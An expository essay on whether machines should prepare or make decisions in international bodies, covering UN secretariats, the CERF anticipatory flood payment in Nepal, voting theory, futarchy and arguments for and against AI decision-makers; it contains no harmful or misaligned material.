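# Machine Bureaucracy and Human Decisions in Global Governance

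## How international bodies decide and what their staff do

Global governance is the making and carrying out of common rules by states and international bodies, without a world government to legislate, tax or police. Governments have founded many organisations by treaty, most with a limited subject, and nearly all of them divide the work between two groups. Delegates of the member states negotiate and vote. A permanent staff, the secretariat, gathers facts, writes papers, translates, keeps the records and carries out what the members have agreed. Language models can now draft, translate and summarise, which is a good part of a secretariat's work. This raises the practical question of how the old division between preparing decisions and making them should apply to machines.

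### Member states and secretariats

The United Nations is the best-known case. Each of its 193 members has one vote in the General Assembly. Most Assembly resolutions are only recommendations, though those on matters such as the budget bind the organisation itself. The Security Council has fifteen members and can bind every state, but any of its five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can veto a decision. The Secretary-General heads the staff, and the UN Charter forbids them to take instructions from any government.

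A typical resolution passes back and forth between members and staff. One or more governments draft a text and bargain over it with the rest. If it would cost money, the Secretary-General must provide an estimate under the Assembly's rules before a committee can recommend it. The adopted text usually contains a mandate, meaning a task for the staff, such as running a programme, sending a mission or writing a report for next year's session. The staff do the task and report back, and the members consider the report when they take up the subject again. According to the United Nations' *Report of the Mandate Implementation Review*, "Mandates are the property and responsibility of Member States", and the staff's role is to implement them.

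A decision is a choice among options that binds or commits an international body, made by those entitled to make it. Preparatory work is everything done to inform that choice beforehand and carry it out afterward. The line between the two is not entirely clear, because member states also let senior officials make certain choices in their name, including choices about large sums of money.

Much of this work has always consisted of handling information. Before 1874, a letter sent abroad depended on treaties between pairs of countries, each with its own rates. The treaty that founded what is now the Universal Postal Union replaced them with common rules, and a small office in Bern collected and circulated the notices that postal administrations needed from one another. The International Telecommunication Union, which began with the telegraph in 1865, keeps a register of radio frequencies so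 that transmitters in neighboring countries do not interfere with each other. No country can forecast the weather from its own stations alone, so weather services exchange observations in common formats set by the World Meteorological Organization. This work has always been political too. Governments fight over who gets a frequency or a satellite position, and they settle it at conferences of their own delegates. Between conferences, governing consists largely of keeping a list accurate and making sure that everybody has the same version.

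### Weber's bureaucracy and Simon's premises

The German sociologist Max Weber (1864–1920) gave the standard description of bureaucracy, the kind of organisation a secretariat is. He used the term neutrally to mean administration by written rules, with a hierarchy of offices, a fixed area of authority for each office, and full-time officials who owe their posts to training and performance. *Weberian Bureaucracy* (2021), an entry in the Oxford Research Encyclopedia of Politics, adds a vocational ethos and an esprit de corps. In his own essay, which Oregon State University's *Bureaucracy* reproduces in English, Weber emphasises that the modern office runs on written files and preserves them in original or draft. He also writes that higher offices supervise lower ones but do not simply have the right to take over their work.

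International secretariats fit Weber's description of bureaucracy imperfectly, since governments press for their own nationals in senior posts. The description still helps to show what a machine could take over. Rules and files are text, which software can read and write, but a competence attaches to an office whose holder answers for how he or she uses it. Weber also thought that trained officials have an advantage over the politicians they serve, which matters a good deal if the official is a machine.

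In *Administrative Behavior* (1947), Herbert Simon, an American political scientist who later helped to found the field of artificial intelligence, distinguished two kinds of premise that every decision needs. A factual premise is a statement about the world that observation could show to be true or false, including a prediction of an action's effects. A value premise is a statement about what ought to be, which observation cannot settle. *Simon and Knight* (Spender, 2024) quotes a later passage in which Simon wrote that reasoning can begin only after it has received its inputs, including "a set of should's, or values to be achieved".

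"The river has a 70 per cent chance of passing the danger level within three days" is a factual premise, while "Missing a flood is worse than paying for one that never comes" is a value premise, which hydrology cannot establish. It would be hard to have machines supply only the facts and member states only the values, for a reason Simon recognised: most goals are means to some further goal. For example, whether handing out cash before a flood does more good than handing it out afterwards is largely a question of fact, though it sounds like a matter of policy. Experts therefore end up settling many questions that appear to be about aims. Simon wanted elected bodies to settle values and administrators to settle facts as far as possible, but accepted that each would have to do some of the other's work.

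### Six roles for a machine

International secretariats have used machines for years. *Anthropology and the AI-Turn in Global Governance* (Sapignoli, 2021) listed the semi-automation of bureaucratic practices among the changes then under way, and found that machine learning was already used in UN food delivery, refugee management and crisis response. The role a machine is given matters most, and the roles below run from the least to the most authority. The examples come from the Central Emergency Response Fund (CERF), the UN's global emergency fund, as described in *CERF Prioritisation and Decision Making* (2025) by OCHA, the UN's humanitarian office. The head of OCHA, the Emergency Relief Coordinator, decides who gets the fund's money.

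| Role | What the machine does | At the emergency fund |
|---|---|---|
| Clerical work | Files, formats, counts | Dashboards draw on a database of every past grant and compute the amount per person |
| Search and summary | Finds documents and condenses them | Language models give an overview of public information on a crisis, with references that staff can check |
| Framing options | Sets out the range of choices | Statistical models give a usual range for the size of a grant |
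| Recommending | Proposes one choice | An AI tool drafts the recommendation to the Coordinator |
| Acting on a rule set in advance | Carries out a choice when a stated condition comes true | Money goes out when a forecast passes a threshold |
| Deciding | Chooses, with binding effect | No machine does this; the Coordinator decides |

Clerical work, search and summary are preparatory work by any definition. Framing options and recommending also count formally, because neither is binding, but people dispute whether they leave the decision with the person who formally makes it. The fund's statistical models take the type of emergency, the money the response requires, the number of people it targets and a risk score for the country, and return the range that past grants would suggest. OCHA firmly maintains that such outputs do not become funding decisions "in an automated or mechanistic way".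 But they give the Coordinator a normal figure, and departing from it requires a reason. The drafting tool has less influence on decisions than its place in the table suggests, because staff reach their conclusion before the tool writes it up in a highly standardised note, which saves hours.

Deciding is clearly distinct from preparation, and the dispute is over whether a machine should ever do it. Acting on a rule set in advance is the hardest role to classify. In one sense it only carries out a decision someone has already made. In December 2024, two days before Cyclone Chido reached Mozambique, the Coordinator granted $4 million on condition that sustained winds at landfall were at least 118 km/h. The Coordinator had made the choice, and only the wind speed was still unknown. But the longer the gap between rule and event, and the more the rule leaves out, the less clear it is that anyone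 has decided the case at hand.

### The Nepal flood payment

The United Nations lists among its 2024 results that OCHA released $3.4 million to humanitarian responders in Nepal six minutes after verified flood warnings. That is too little time for a meeting, so any deliberation about whether to pay must have happened earlier.

Member states had acted almost nineteen years earlier, when the General Assembly created the fund by consensus on 15 December 2005, as the United Nations' *Under-Secretary-General Welcomes General Assembly's Adoption of New Central Emergency Response Fund* (2005) records. Under the fund's rules, the Coordinator decides on individual grants. In 2021 the Coordinator endorsed a framework for floods in Nepal, and in 2023 extended it by two years with up to $6.5 million, according to OCHA's *Addendum to the 2022 Anticipatory Action Framework for Floods in Nepal* (2023).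 The extension required the agencies to learn from a first activation in October 2022 and required planning in the country to absorb the approach. The original plan, OCHA's *Anticipatory Action Framework*, promised money "as automatically as possible" once a river basin met the triggers.

OCHA's own data centre designed those triggers. The Centre for Humanitarian Data's *Triggering anticipatory action for floods in Nepal* sets out two stages:

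- **Readiness.** A computer model of the world's rivers, the Global Flood Awareness System, gives a 70 per cent chance, seven days ahead, that the flow will exceed a level expected once every two years. The fund then pays out the whole agreed sum, but the agencies may spend only about 3 per cent of it.
- **Action.** Nepal's Department of Hydrology and Meteorology issues an alert, and in addition either the model's three-day forecast shows the same 70 per cent chance or the river has already passed the government's danger level. The agencies may then spend the rest.

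The analysts chose the thresholds by comparing the forecasts with past floods and counting the false alarms and misses. They also expected the action trigger would sometimes come without a readiness stage before it.

The World Food Programme's *Anticipatory Action Activation* reports that on 28 September 2024 the department's bulletin showed a very high risk of flooding on the Koshi river, and that the conditions for action were met on 29 September. CERF's *Turning the tide* counts the six minutes from the trigger, so they measure only the speed of the payment. Storms had already caused floods and landslides in 21 of Nepal's 77 districts on 27 and 28 September, according to CERF's allocation report on Nepal.

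The Coordinator mostly made the decision in 2021 and 2023. On the day itself, a river model, a gauge and a government bulletin supplied the one fact still missing. OCHA describes the process after a framework is in place as "more or less automated, requiring little further decision-making". On this reading, the machinery carried out a human choice well, but the choice of threshold was not purely technical.

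The 70 per cent threshold determines how many false alarms the fund will pay for in order to catch one more real flood, so this technical setting contains a value premise. Analysts worked out the threshold and the Coordinator endorsed it. No government voted on it in New York, although Nepal's authorities helped draw up the framework.

Distributing the money also required human decisions. Households left off the lists complained, and the district disaster committee asked for a full re-verification. It also insisted on bank transfers, so people without accounts had to open them, and public holidays added to the delay. Two municipalities in the plan had seen little flooding and declined the help. At the government's request, officials redirected some of the money to Kavrepalanchowk, a badly flooded district outside the plan. The programme reached 185,809 people against a target of 138,414,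 but the UN team in Nepal ticked only "partially" in CERF's report when asked whether the funds had led to fast delivery. The rule had settled whether to pay and how much, but local officials still had to decide who should receive the money, which took them far longer than six minutes.

Anticipatory action frameworks are spreading. By mid-November 2025, CERF (2025) had committed money to 25 of them, some still in development, in 20 countries, and had paid out $147 million since 2020. The framework for Cuba released $4 million within four minutes, days before Hurricane Melissa arrived. Nepal's government has since endorsed its own national framework (Anticipation Hub, *Nepal endorses its national anticipatory action framework*).

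### The question and four views of it

A flood payment is a narrow task with a measurable trigger. Most of what a secretariat prepares, such as a report on a peace mission or a draft text on trade, has no comparable measurement to rely on. The wider question is whether machines could do that staff work, so that international bodies could govern more than they do now, and whether people would still make the decisions.

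One view is that machines should serve only as staff, which would free governments to decide more matters with better information. Another would let machines also make some of the decisions, where they prove more competent or more impartial than governments. A third view, opposed to both, is that preparing a decision gives a share in power, since whoever selects the facts and frames the options has already partly decided. Some would keep human officials in their posts even if machines did the work as well, because an official can object, refuse or warn the public.

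## The case for machines as staff and humans as deciders

People who want to keep machines as staff usually make two claims. The practical claim is that governments lack time to read and think, and that machines could give them more. The philosophical claim is that no machine, however capable, could outperform people at choosing for a group whose members want different things. The claims are independent, since a government could use machines to save its diplomats' time and still doubt that human choices are special.

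### Attention as the scarce resource

Herbert Simon made the practical claim in a 1971 lecture, "Designing Organizations for an Information-Rich World". Conversable Economist (2015), an economics blog, reprints long passages from it, including the line that "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention". Simon compared information to rabbits, which multiply until lettuce is scarce. Information likewise uses up its readers' time, and Simon thought that most of the burden falls on them.

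In an international body, reading a report takes far more time in total than writing it. Suppose an official takes sixteen hours to write a report and a delegate takes one hour to read it. If all 193 delegations read it, they spend 193 hours, about twelve times what the secretariat spent. If a language model cuts the writing to one hour, the secretariat saves fifteen hours, but the delegations still spend 193 hours reading. If the official then uses the free time to write more reports, the delegations are worse off than before.

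Simon's rule for avoiding this, quoted in *Information and Attention*, is that a computer or a new office lightens the load on the rest of an organisation only if it "absorbs more information previously received by others than it produces". It can do this by storing material that others would otherwise receive, or by condensing it into something quicker to read. Simon complained that designers usually begin with what a system will supply, when the crucial question is how much information it will keep away from everyone else.

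His example of getting this wrong, recounted in *Useful thoughts on attention and information overload from 1971* (Caulfield, 2018), was a foreign ministry. Its teletypes fell behind with incoming dispatches whenever a lot was happening in the world, so the ministry replaced them with line printers of much greater capacity. Apparently nobody asked whether the foreign minister and the other readers could process the larger volume.

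The same language model can help or harm by Simon's test, depending on whether it takes in more information than it gives out. It helps when it condenses 193 governments' replies to a questionnaire into two pages on where they agree and differ, and harms when every office uses it to submit a longer paper.

The test measures only the load on readers, and the other speakers in 1971 raised further concerns. Karl Deutsch, a political scientist, pointed out that paying attention includes noticing what does not fit, interpreting it, choosing a response and learning from the result, all of which takes memory. He also wanted some redundancy in an organisation so that a single bottleneck could not eliminate something important. Martin Shubik, an economist, warned that it is easy to swindle people with financial details they do not understand. A secretariat that sent every government only the same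 machine-written summary would do well on Simon's test but would lack the redundancy Deutsch wanted.

People are supposed to spend the hours that machines save on the work of deciding, such as bargaining over a text or working out what a government could accept. Whether governments would then take on more shared business depends on what holds them back now, which may not be a lack of information.

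### Hanson's markets and Buterin's steering wheel

The economist Robin Hanson has argued since 2000 that government should separate questions of value from questions of fact. His slogan for the scheme, in *Futarchy*, is "vote values, but bet beliefs". On the podcast Clearer Thinking, he described democracy as a system for aggregating values combined with a system for aggregating information. He said that the information system works badly and that he would replace only that part.

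Under futarchy, elected representatives define a measure of national welfare, to be calculated after the fact. When somebody proposes a policy, speculators bet on future welfare in two markets. Bets in one market count only if the government adopts the policy, and bets in the other count only if it does not. The proposal becomes law if the prices clearly show that it would raise expected welfare.

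Hanson had national governments in mind, but an international body could in principle do the same. Suppose the member states agree on a flood safety index from 0 to 100, to be computed in ten years, and someone proposes that they share their river data. Traders pay 62 for a contract that pays the value of the index if they share the data, and 58 for one that pays it if they do not. The first price is clearly higher, so the proposal passes, and traders in the other market get their money back. If the index stands at 65 ten years later, someone who bought at 62 gains 3.

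Hanson cites evidence that speculative markets forecast well. Orange juice futures improve on government weather forecasts, and betting markets have beaten Hewlett Packard's official forecasts of its own printer sales. But nobody was using those prices to decide whether to adopt a policy. A price conditional on adoption is harder to interpret, because it reflects what adoption would reveal about existing conditions as well as what it would cause. If traders think the members will adopt data-sharing only when relations among them are already good, the price of the first contract will be high partly because of those good relations. *Shall we vote on values, but bet on beliefs?* (Hanson 2013) works through thirty-three design issues and does not present the scheme as ready-made.

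People would also decide less under this scheme than the word "decider" suggests. The member states would choose the index, including how many dollars of damage count as much as one death, but they would never vote on whether to share river data. Hanson wrote about human speculators, but software can trade too, and if it did most of the trading, machines would in effect be choosing the policies.

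Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, describes a version of this arrangement in *AI as the engine, humans as the steering wheel* (2025). People make a small number of careful judgements, and many competing AI systems extend them to far more decisions. People at the Ethereum Foundation have tried a method of this kind, which they call distilled human judgment, in a competition to divide money among open-source software projects.

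An international fund might receive 1,000 applications and have a jury with time to judge only 100 of them properly. Anybody may enter a model that scores all 1,000. The organisers compare each model's scores with the jury's on those 100, then use the closest models, or a weighted mix of them, to decide the other 900. Since entrants do not know which 100 the jury has judged, they have to try to predict the jury's scores for all 1,000.

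Unlike futarchy, this does not require anyone to write their values down as a formula, which people are bad at. It also avoids putting a single AI system in charge. But it will work poorly on applications unlike any the jury saw, and it doesn't remove disagreement within the jury. If half the jurors favour the poorest countries and half favour the deadliest crises, the best-fitting model may follow a compromise that no juror would defend.

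Traders Union's *Vitalik Buterin outlines AI vision for decentralized governance* reports that Buterin has since called "AI becomes the government" a dystopian idea. He also traced the core weakness of democratic systems to attention, much as Simon might have done. In *AI With Us, Not Without Us*, Buterin (2026) wants AI to be a bicycle for the mind and warns against a monoculture where everyone depends on copies of the same system.

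### Choosing as a different kind of task

Both proposals take for granted that people should supply the values. The argument for this assumption can be set out in four steps:

1. One chooser outperforms another only if some standard makes the first one's results better.
2. Forecasting, translating and summarising have such standards. The river either passes the danger level or it doesn't.
3. Choosing for people who disagree about aims has no standard that an outsider could meet in their place.
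4. So machines cannot outperform humans at social decision-making, however capable they become.

Even if machines cannot be better than people at making such choices, it does not follow that people should make them. That conclusion needs a further premise, such as that people are entitled to make the choices they will have to live under.

The legal scholar Aziz Huq gave an early explicit statement of the idea in 2020, writing that machines "cannot (yet?) resolve the difficult and inescapably normative questions" of politics (quoted in Cox 2026, *Hardwiring Hercules?*). The "yet" makes this a technical limit that engineers might remove. Goodman (2021), a philosopher at Oxford, made the stronger claim that there are some kinds of choices AI cannot and should not resolve. *The epistemic impossibility of an artificial intelligence take over* (2023) draws the line between means and ends, and reserves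 questions about a society's values and goals for democratic procedures. Hanson's slogan is older than all of these, but it concerns only who should supply the values, not whether machines would choose badly.

Most of the dispute is about step 3. People defend it by arguing that there is no agreed standard for which choice is better, that only the people concerned have the necessary preferences, or that a decision is binding because of who made it. These defences have different weaknesses, and a reply to one often doesn't answer the others.

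### No agreed standard

Goodman's argument concerns hard choices, in which neither option is better but the two are not equal either. Philosophers call such options "on a par". Suppose a fund can spend $10 million on relief for either a drought or an earthquake, and after long study neither seems the better use. If the two were equal, an extra $100,000 for the drought should make it the better choice. Usually it doesn't, so the two weren't equal. A machine that scores each option has to rank one above the other or rate them equal, and will therefore misdescribe the choice.

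A 2021 essay in the New Statesman develops the same thought. It concludes that people could safely hand over many of their decisions to AI if engineers could build AI that respected these features of human values, but that otherwise AI should be limited to jobs such as crunching numbers. So a critic can think that current machines get values wrong without thinking that all machines must.

Measurement is also a problem. Machine learning works best where developers can score the results, but Prewitt (2024) observes in *Will AI Improve Exponentially At Value Judgments?* that an objective metric for separating excellence from persuasive nonsense is especially hard to find in morality. Without one, a developer could not easily tell whether a new model made wiser choices than the last or only argued for them more persuasively.

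Hard choices trouble even a single person. A group faces a further difficulty, even if each member has a clear ranking of the options. Suppose an assembly of 193 states decides by simple majority whether to set up a large famine fund, a small one or none.

| Bloc | States | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amber | 70 | Large | Small | None |
| Blue | 65 | Small | None | Large |
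| Coral | 58 | None | Large | Small |

Amber wants as much relief as possible. Blue wants some relief but worries about the cost. Coral would prefer no fund and thinks a small one would be the worst option, because it would have a staff and an office but too little money to stop a famine.

Between the large fund and the small one, Amber and Coral vote for the large one, which wins by 128 to 65. Between the small fund and none, the small fund wins by 135 to 58. But between the large fund and none, Blue and Coral outvote Amber by 123 to 70 and choose to have no fund. Whatever the assembly picks, a majority would prefer something else. The order of voting therefore decides the result. If two options face each other first and the winner faces the third, the option that enters last always wins.

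If states scored the options by points instead, the winner could depend on whether a losing option was on the ballot. Suppose each state gives two points to its first choice and one to its second. The small fund wins with 200 points, ahead of the large fund with 198 and no fund with 181. If the assembly then strikes no fund from the ballot, the large fund beats the small one by 128 votes to 65, even though no state has changed its preferences.

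The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no cleverer rule avoids all such trouble. Suppose there are at least three options and a finite number of voters, at least two. Arrow looked for a rule that turns the voters' rankings into a single group ranking, complete and free of cycles, and that meets four conditions:

- It works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
- If every voter ranks X above Y, so does the group.
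- The group's order of X and Y depends only on how the voters order X and Y.
- No single voter's preferences always become the group's preferences.

No rule satisfies all four. Majority voting on pairs of options meets the last three but can produce a cycle. The points system always gives a ranking without cycles, but it violates the third condition, as the disappearing option showed.

More computing power would not help find a rule that meets all of Arrow's conditions, because his proof covers every possible rule, including rules too complicated for any computer to run. A faster machine can only apply a rule more quickly, which is useful for voting rules that require an enormous amount of calculation to find the winner.

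Information about how strongly each government feels might help, since Arrow's rules take in only rankings. If the cost of a large fund would ruin Blue, while Amber only slightly prefers the large fund, the small fund looks like the sensible outcome. A machine could collect this information from every government. Somebody would still have to decide how to compare the strength of one government's preference with another's, and whether a state of a billion people counts for more than a state of ten thousand. These are value premises in Simon's sense, and the members could disagree about them in the same way. Hanson's scheme runs into this problem when the members vote on the welfare measure.

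The argument from standards therefore identifies a real limit, but the same theorem applies to human assemblies and machines. A human assembly gets out of a voting cycle by something like the chair's choice of voting order, which is no wiser than a coin toss. If no choice is better than the others, neither human delegates nor a machine can claim superior judgement.

It also covers less than it seems, since many bad decisions are bad by everybody's standards. A body may be about to adopt a text when all its members would prefer another that nobody has thought of. In the example, all three blocs might like a fund that starts small and grows only if it reaches people in time. A machine that found such an option would improve the outcome without resolving any disagreement about values, and finding options is already a job for staff.

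Cox, a law professor, makes a related argument against those who favour machines. They usually answer complaints about a machine's bias or coldness by saying that humans have the same faults, so people have a right only to the better decision, whoever makes it. Cox calls this the Better Decision Argument and replies that it assumes we know what "better" is, which we often do not, even when we have all the facts. She also thinks it is irrational to just pick an objective and build it in, because that ignores how much is at stake if the objective is wrong. She ends by suggesting that machines may help judges think through this kind of uncertainty, so she does not exclude them from questions of value altogether.

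### Private and unfinished preferences

Even if some collective choices are better than others, one can argue that only the people concerned know enough to make them. A government has good reason to hide what it would settle for, because a delegation that admits it would accept a small fund will probably get one. Other preferences form only during the talks. A delegate may arrive with instructions, hear what a large fund would mean for a drought-stricken neighbour, telephone the capital and come back with a different position.

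*Toward AI That Understands Self and Others* (Takahashi, 2026) offers a theory of why people with the same information can still reach different conclusions. People who watch the same event may be trying to answer different questions about it, so one sees a safety risk and another sees a civil rights issue. Takahashi wants AI to help people understand each other's views without forcing them to agree. The paper is theoretical and leaves most testing to later work, but it fits the experience of negotiators who have shared all the facts and still disagree.

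The argument from preferences gets weaker as machines get better at learning what people want. In February 2026 Buterin proposed personal AI agents that would learn from a user's past actions and vote on the user's behalf in online organisations, according to BeTrueCore's *Vitalik Buterin proposes that AI votes for us*. BeTrueCore agrees that low turnout and social pressure distort such votes, but wants people to cast their own votes, protected by cryptography. It is promoting a rival system, though its objection doesn't depend on that.

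A foreign ministry could train a similar agent on its voting record and let it handle a thousand minor items overnight. The record would be a poor guide where the government had changed, or where it had traded its vote for support on something else, because a traded vote would reflect the bargain rather than the government's preference. Asking the ministry directly should work better. Cox describes research on machines that start out uncertain about what a person wants, act cautiously and ask the person questions. Her reservation is that these systems usually infer people's aims from their choices, which often differ from what they would endorse on reflection.

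Better questions do not remove the incentive to lie. Under the points system in the example, the small fund wins, which is Coral's worst outcome. If Coral falsely claims to want the large fund most and no fund second, the large fund wins with 256 points, and Coral is better off. A machine that took every government's answer at face value would reward the lie. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that, with three or more possible outcomes, every rule that picks a winner from rankings without using chance either sometimes lets a voter gain by lying or makes one voter a dictator. If a machine chose on the basis of stated preferences, governments would soon state them strategically. Human assemblies are just as exposed to this problem, so it is not a reason to prefer them.

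Suppose, however, that despite all of this a machine could predict, on the first morning of a two-week conference, the exact text the governments would agree on at the end. The conference would still seem to have a purpose, because ministers have to defend their concessions at home, and they can hardly do so if they learned of them from a forecast. This reason for wanting humans to decide has little to do with what they know.

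### Decisions that bind because of who made them

On this view, being good at predicting or improving decisions does not entitle a machine to make them. Even if a machine predicted perfectly how the General Assembly would vote on next year's budget, members would owe nothing under that budget until the Assembly had voted. A better budget from another source would not bind them either. Similarly, a state is bound by a treaty because it consented to it, and even a well-drafted treaty has no force if no state has joined it.

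In United Nations University's *Rational Opacity*, Tshilidzi Marwala puts the point in terms of legitimacy, arguing that a decision can be statistically optimal and still be unjust if nobody can explain it, contest it or answer for it. Those conditions do not all favour humans. Cox argues that a judge who responds rationally to uncertainty about what the law ought to require will not generally give an explanation that matches the real reasoning. A body could also allow appeals against a machine's rulings, perhaps more cheaply than against a person's.

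Accountability for a decision is harder to delegate to a model, because a model cannot lose office as a government can. But people can also use machines to avoid blame. United Nations University's *Artificial intelligence and deliberation* asks whether a person who made a bad decision on a machine's advice gets to blame the technology.

The argument from authority requires only the premise that states are bound by what they have agreed to. It does not assume that machines are worse than humans at anything, so unlike the arguments from standards and preferences, it does not weaken as machines improve. It also does not depend on democracy, so it can apply in an international body where many of the governments did not win a free election.

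The argument from authority supports a human choice somewhere in the chain, but it doesn't by itself support one in every case. If a decision binds because the members made it, the members can also decide to be bound by a procedure, and they already do. The General Assembly divides the UN's costs among the members largely by a formula based on national income, and applies the result for three years at a time. No one thinks the Assembly has given up the decision by using a formula. The flood payment in Nepal went further, because an official acting under the Assembly's authority had approved a rule that released money without another decision on the day. Someone who fully accepted the argument could let a machine award every grant from a fund, provided the members had voted for the arrangement and could end it.

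The remaining dispute is about what Cox calls the "scope of choice", meaning how much to decide at once. A diner can order dish by dish or choose a set menu. Using a machine, at least of the usual kind, is like choosing the set menu, because people fix a rule or an objective that then settles many cases they have not looked at. Cox illustrates the trade-off with a driver's rule not to swerve for squirrels. The rule is worth fixing in advance because swerving is instinctive and puts the car in a ditch, but it fails for kangaroos, which are dangerous to hit. Whether to rely on the rule depends on how often the driver meets each animal and how bad the mistakes would be.

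An international body likewise has reason to decide broadly where cases are frequent and alike and delay leads to deaths, as with floods on a river that has years of records. It has reason to decide narrowly where a new case might reveal that its members never agreed on the principle. A rule for when to send peacekeepers would probably fail with the first country that did not fit it. Cox admits that choosing the right scope is a terribly difficult problem and does not offer a solution.

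### Clarifying a trade-off without settling it

In *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, Caputo (2026) tries to define where machines should stop by sorting the work of American government agencies into three types. The simplest is applying fixed criteria to large numbers of cases, such as claims for disability benefits, and Caputo expects AI to improve it significantly. Technical rulemaking is harder. The US government recently took three years and had to process 700,000 comments to change one number, its limit for fine particles in the air. AI could make the evidence for such rules easier to assemble and easier for outsiders to check.

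The third type consists of conflicts between values, such as the conflict between drug safety and patients' access to new drugs. Caputo holds that these need democratic legitimation, which no technical system can supply, however capable it is. A system that claimed to resolve them would risk "values laundering", his term for hiding a choice about values behind an appearance of neutral calculation. AI should instead clarify the decision by setting out the trade-offs and who would win and lose under each option.

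The flood trigger in Nepal shows what clarifying could mean in practice. Let *p* be the chance of a flood, *L* the harm that an early payment prevents when a flood comes, and *C* the cost of paying when none comes. Paying is worthwhile when *p* × *L* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *C*, which is when *p* is above *C* / (*C* + *L*). On this simple model, the trigger's 70 per cent threshold makes sense only if *C* is about 2.3 times *L*, meaning that paying in vain is more than twice as bad as failing to pay before a real flood.

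The model assumes that the forecast probabilities are accurate, and it leaves out a reason for caution, which is that money spent on a false alarm is unavailable when a real flood arrives. The analysts did not use it to choose their threshold either. But a minister from a flooded district could dispute the ratio of 2.3, whereas it is less obvious how they could dispute a threshold of 70 per cent. A machine that reported only the "optimal" threshold would present the judgement behind that ratio as a technical result. It would be doing excellent staff work if it also showed the ratio and the false alarms and missed floods to expect at other thresholds.

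The example also shows a difficulty with Caputo's categories. He classes setting air quality standards as technical rulemaking, yet he lists among its tasks deciding how much cost a given reduction in risk justifies. That decision involves a conflict between values, but because it arises during technical work, nobody may think to refer it to a legislature. An international secretariat that reserved "political" questions for the member states and gave the technical ones to a machine would hand over many value premises without noticing. This laundering of value judgments as technical ones predates AI, and Caputo notes that critics have described scientific advice to governments in much the same terms.

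Caputo's position is also less strict than the phrase "however capable" suggests, since he writes later in the same discussion that AI systems truly aligned with the public good would need less oversight. The two statements are compatible if democratic bodies authorise a system and then check it less often as they come to trust it. This arrangement would satisfy the argument from authority, but people would decide far fewer cases than they do now.

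## The case for letting machines decide, and how they have done in experiments

Writers who defend machine decision-makers mostly leave the choice of aims to people, but would give machines the authority to choose policies and put them into effect. They can therefore accept that machines are no better than people at choosing values and still favour a large role for machines in government, since most government work comes after that choice. Whether machines would do this work better is partly an empirical question, and researchers have begun to test it.

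### Sætra's magical decision box

Sætra (2020), in *A shallow defence of a technocracy of artificial intelligence*, imagines a society that discovers a box of unknown origin. People enter goals and constraints, and the box produces policies. Rigorous tests show that these policies meet the goals significantly better than the policies of human experts, with no major errors so far. Nobody can work out how the box reasons. Sætra, a Norwegian political theorist, asks whether the society should use it, and his argument that it should has three premises:

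1. A society should judge policies by its fundamental moral values, and finding those values is the first purpose of politics.
2. It should carry out the policies that this judgement ranks best.
3. AI is better than humans at finding and enacting the best policies in certain areas of science, engineering and complex social and economic affairs.

It follows that AI should have the power to make policy in those areas. Sætra did not think the AI of 2020 could do this, and he says readers can disregard the paper if the third premise never comes true. He calls the defence shallow because it is incomplete until it has dealt with objections, and because he sets aside some large ones, including bias, privacy and the loss of liberty.

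Sætra considers five objections. The first is Aristotle's idea that people need political activity to live well, and the second is that they will not accept a government in which they have no part. He replies that few people help to make policy now, and that they might find it easier to take part in politics if it were confined to fundamental values. He cites WeBuildAI, a project in which people helped to design the algorithm for a food donation service. The service became more efficient, and people thought its results were fairer. He admits that this may not satisfy anyone who needs full participation.

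Another objection is that machines should not make decisions that affect people's wellbeing because they lack morality. Sætra answers that this rule would forbid even brake assistance in cars. But the driver wants the car to stop, whereas a policy binds people who may oppose it, so the example does not show that it is acceptable for a machine to have authority over them.

On transparency, he says that politicians do not follow their economists' reasoning either, and can judge a tax system by its results. He adds that "if nothing is hidden or secret, a decision is by definition transparent". This is a weak reply, since publishing a billion numbers would meet that definition. On accountability, he proposes holding the machine's makers legally liable or setting up a human council to control it. He concedes that politicians would not control such a machine in the way they now control their officials.

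Sætra thinks none of these objections defeats the argument, provided that people keep control of society's basic values through a democratic process and can supervise the machine and replace it if it fails. He notes that the Covid-19 pandemic disrupted many models trained on normal behaviour. He also warns that putting AI in power partly puts its makers in power, and that most of them want profits. The thought experiment avoids this problem because its magical box has no maker, but the problem remains for real AI.

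His first premise, which refers to the values of "the society in question", is the hardest part of the argument to apply to global governance. The UN's member states often disagree about values, and a council asked to state the values they share could run into the same voting cycles as the assembly choosing a famine fund. The argument fits better where governments have already agreed by treaty on a narrow goal, such as keeping radio transmitters from interfering with each other.

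Sætra has since sounded more cautious. In Pondering AI's *The Problem of Democracy with Henrik Skaug Sætra*, he says that every system has some technocracy but that "we should be wary of trying to go all out". According to a University of Oslo summary of one of his talks, people who care about human involvement in politics may need new and stronger defences of it, and in particular can't rely on machines continuing to make worse policy than humans.

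### Gooen's 99.99 per cent

Ozzie Gooen, who works on forecasting and decision tools, cares more about honest leaders than clever policies. His essay *A Case for Superhuman Governance, using AI* proposes software that would monitor and advise politicians and executives, and help organisations negotiate with each other. He hopes organisations could reach a "99.99" per cent rate of avoiding corruption or lying, which he thinks human oversight alone could not achieve for a team of twenty people.

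The arithmetic supports him on that point. If each of twenty officials independently has a 99.99 per cent chance of staying honest for a year, the chance that all twenty do is only 99.8 per cent. Gooen's most practical suggestion is to require both a human and an AI to authorise sensitive actions. Suppose one official in a hundred would approve a corrupt payment and the machine would miss one such payment in a hundred. If the two failures are independent, only one corrupt attempt in 10,000 gets through, which is his target.

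But the failures may not be independent. Somebody who can bribe the official may also be able to influence the people who configure the machine, and then the second check adds little. The target is also hard to verify. A tester would need about 30,000 trials without a failure to be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below one in 10,000. Even then, real fraudsters would invent methods the trials did not include.

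Gooen considers three objections: that the scheme would give dangerous AI a route to power, make institutions too complicated to understand, and make people overconfident. He replies that weak, heavily restricted systems can do much of the monitoring without executive powers, and that consistent software might make leaders' decisions more predictable. He treats overconfidence as a real risk, and mostly hopes that researchers will stay realistic.

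When a reader worried about dismantling old institutions, Gooen replied that he wanted "augmenting" and did not recommend replacing top executives with AI any time soon. This puts him close to the view that machines should be staff. Still, a machine whose approval is required has a veto, and a veto can carry great power, as it does for the permanent members of the Security Council.

### Lessons from administrative law

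Legislatures have long handed power to agencies that know more than they do and may pursue their own aims. In *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, Caputo (2025) asks what American administrative law can teach about handing power to machines. The paper is about using AI to govern AI, and Caputo calls the analysis preliminary, but its lessons apply more generally.

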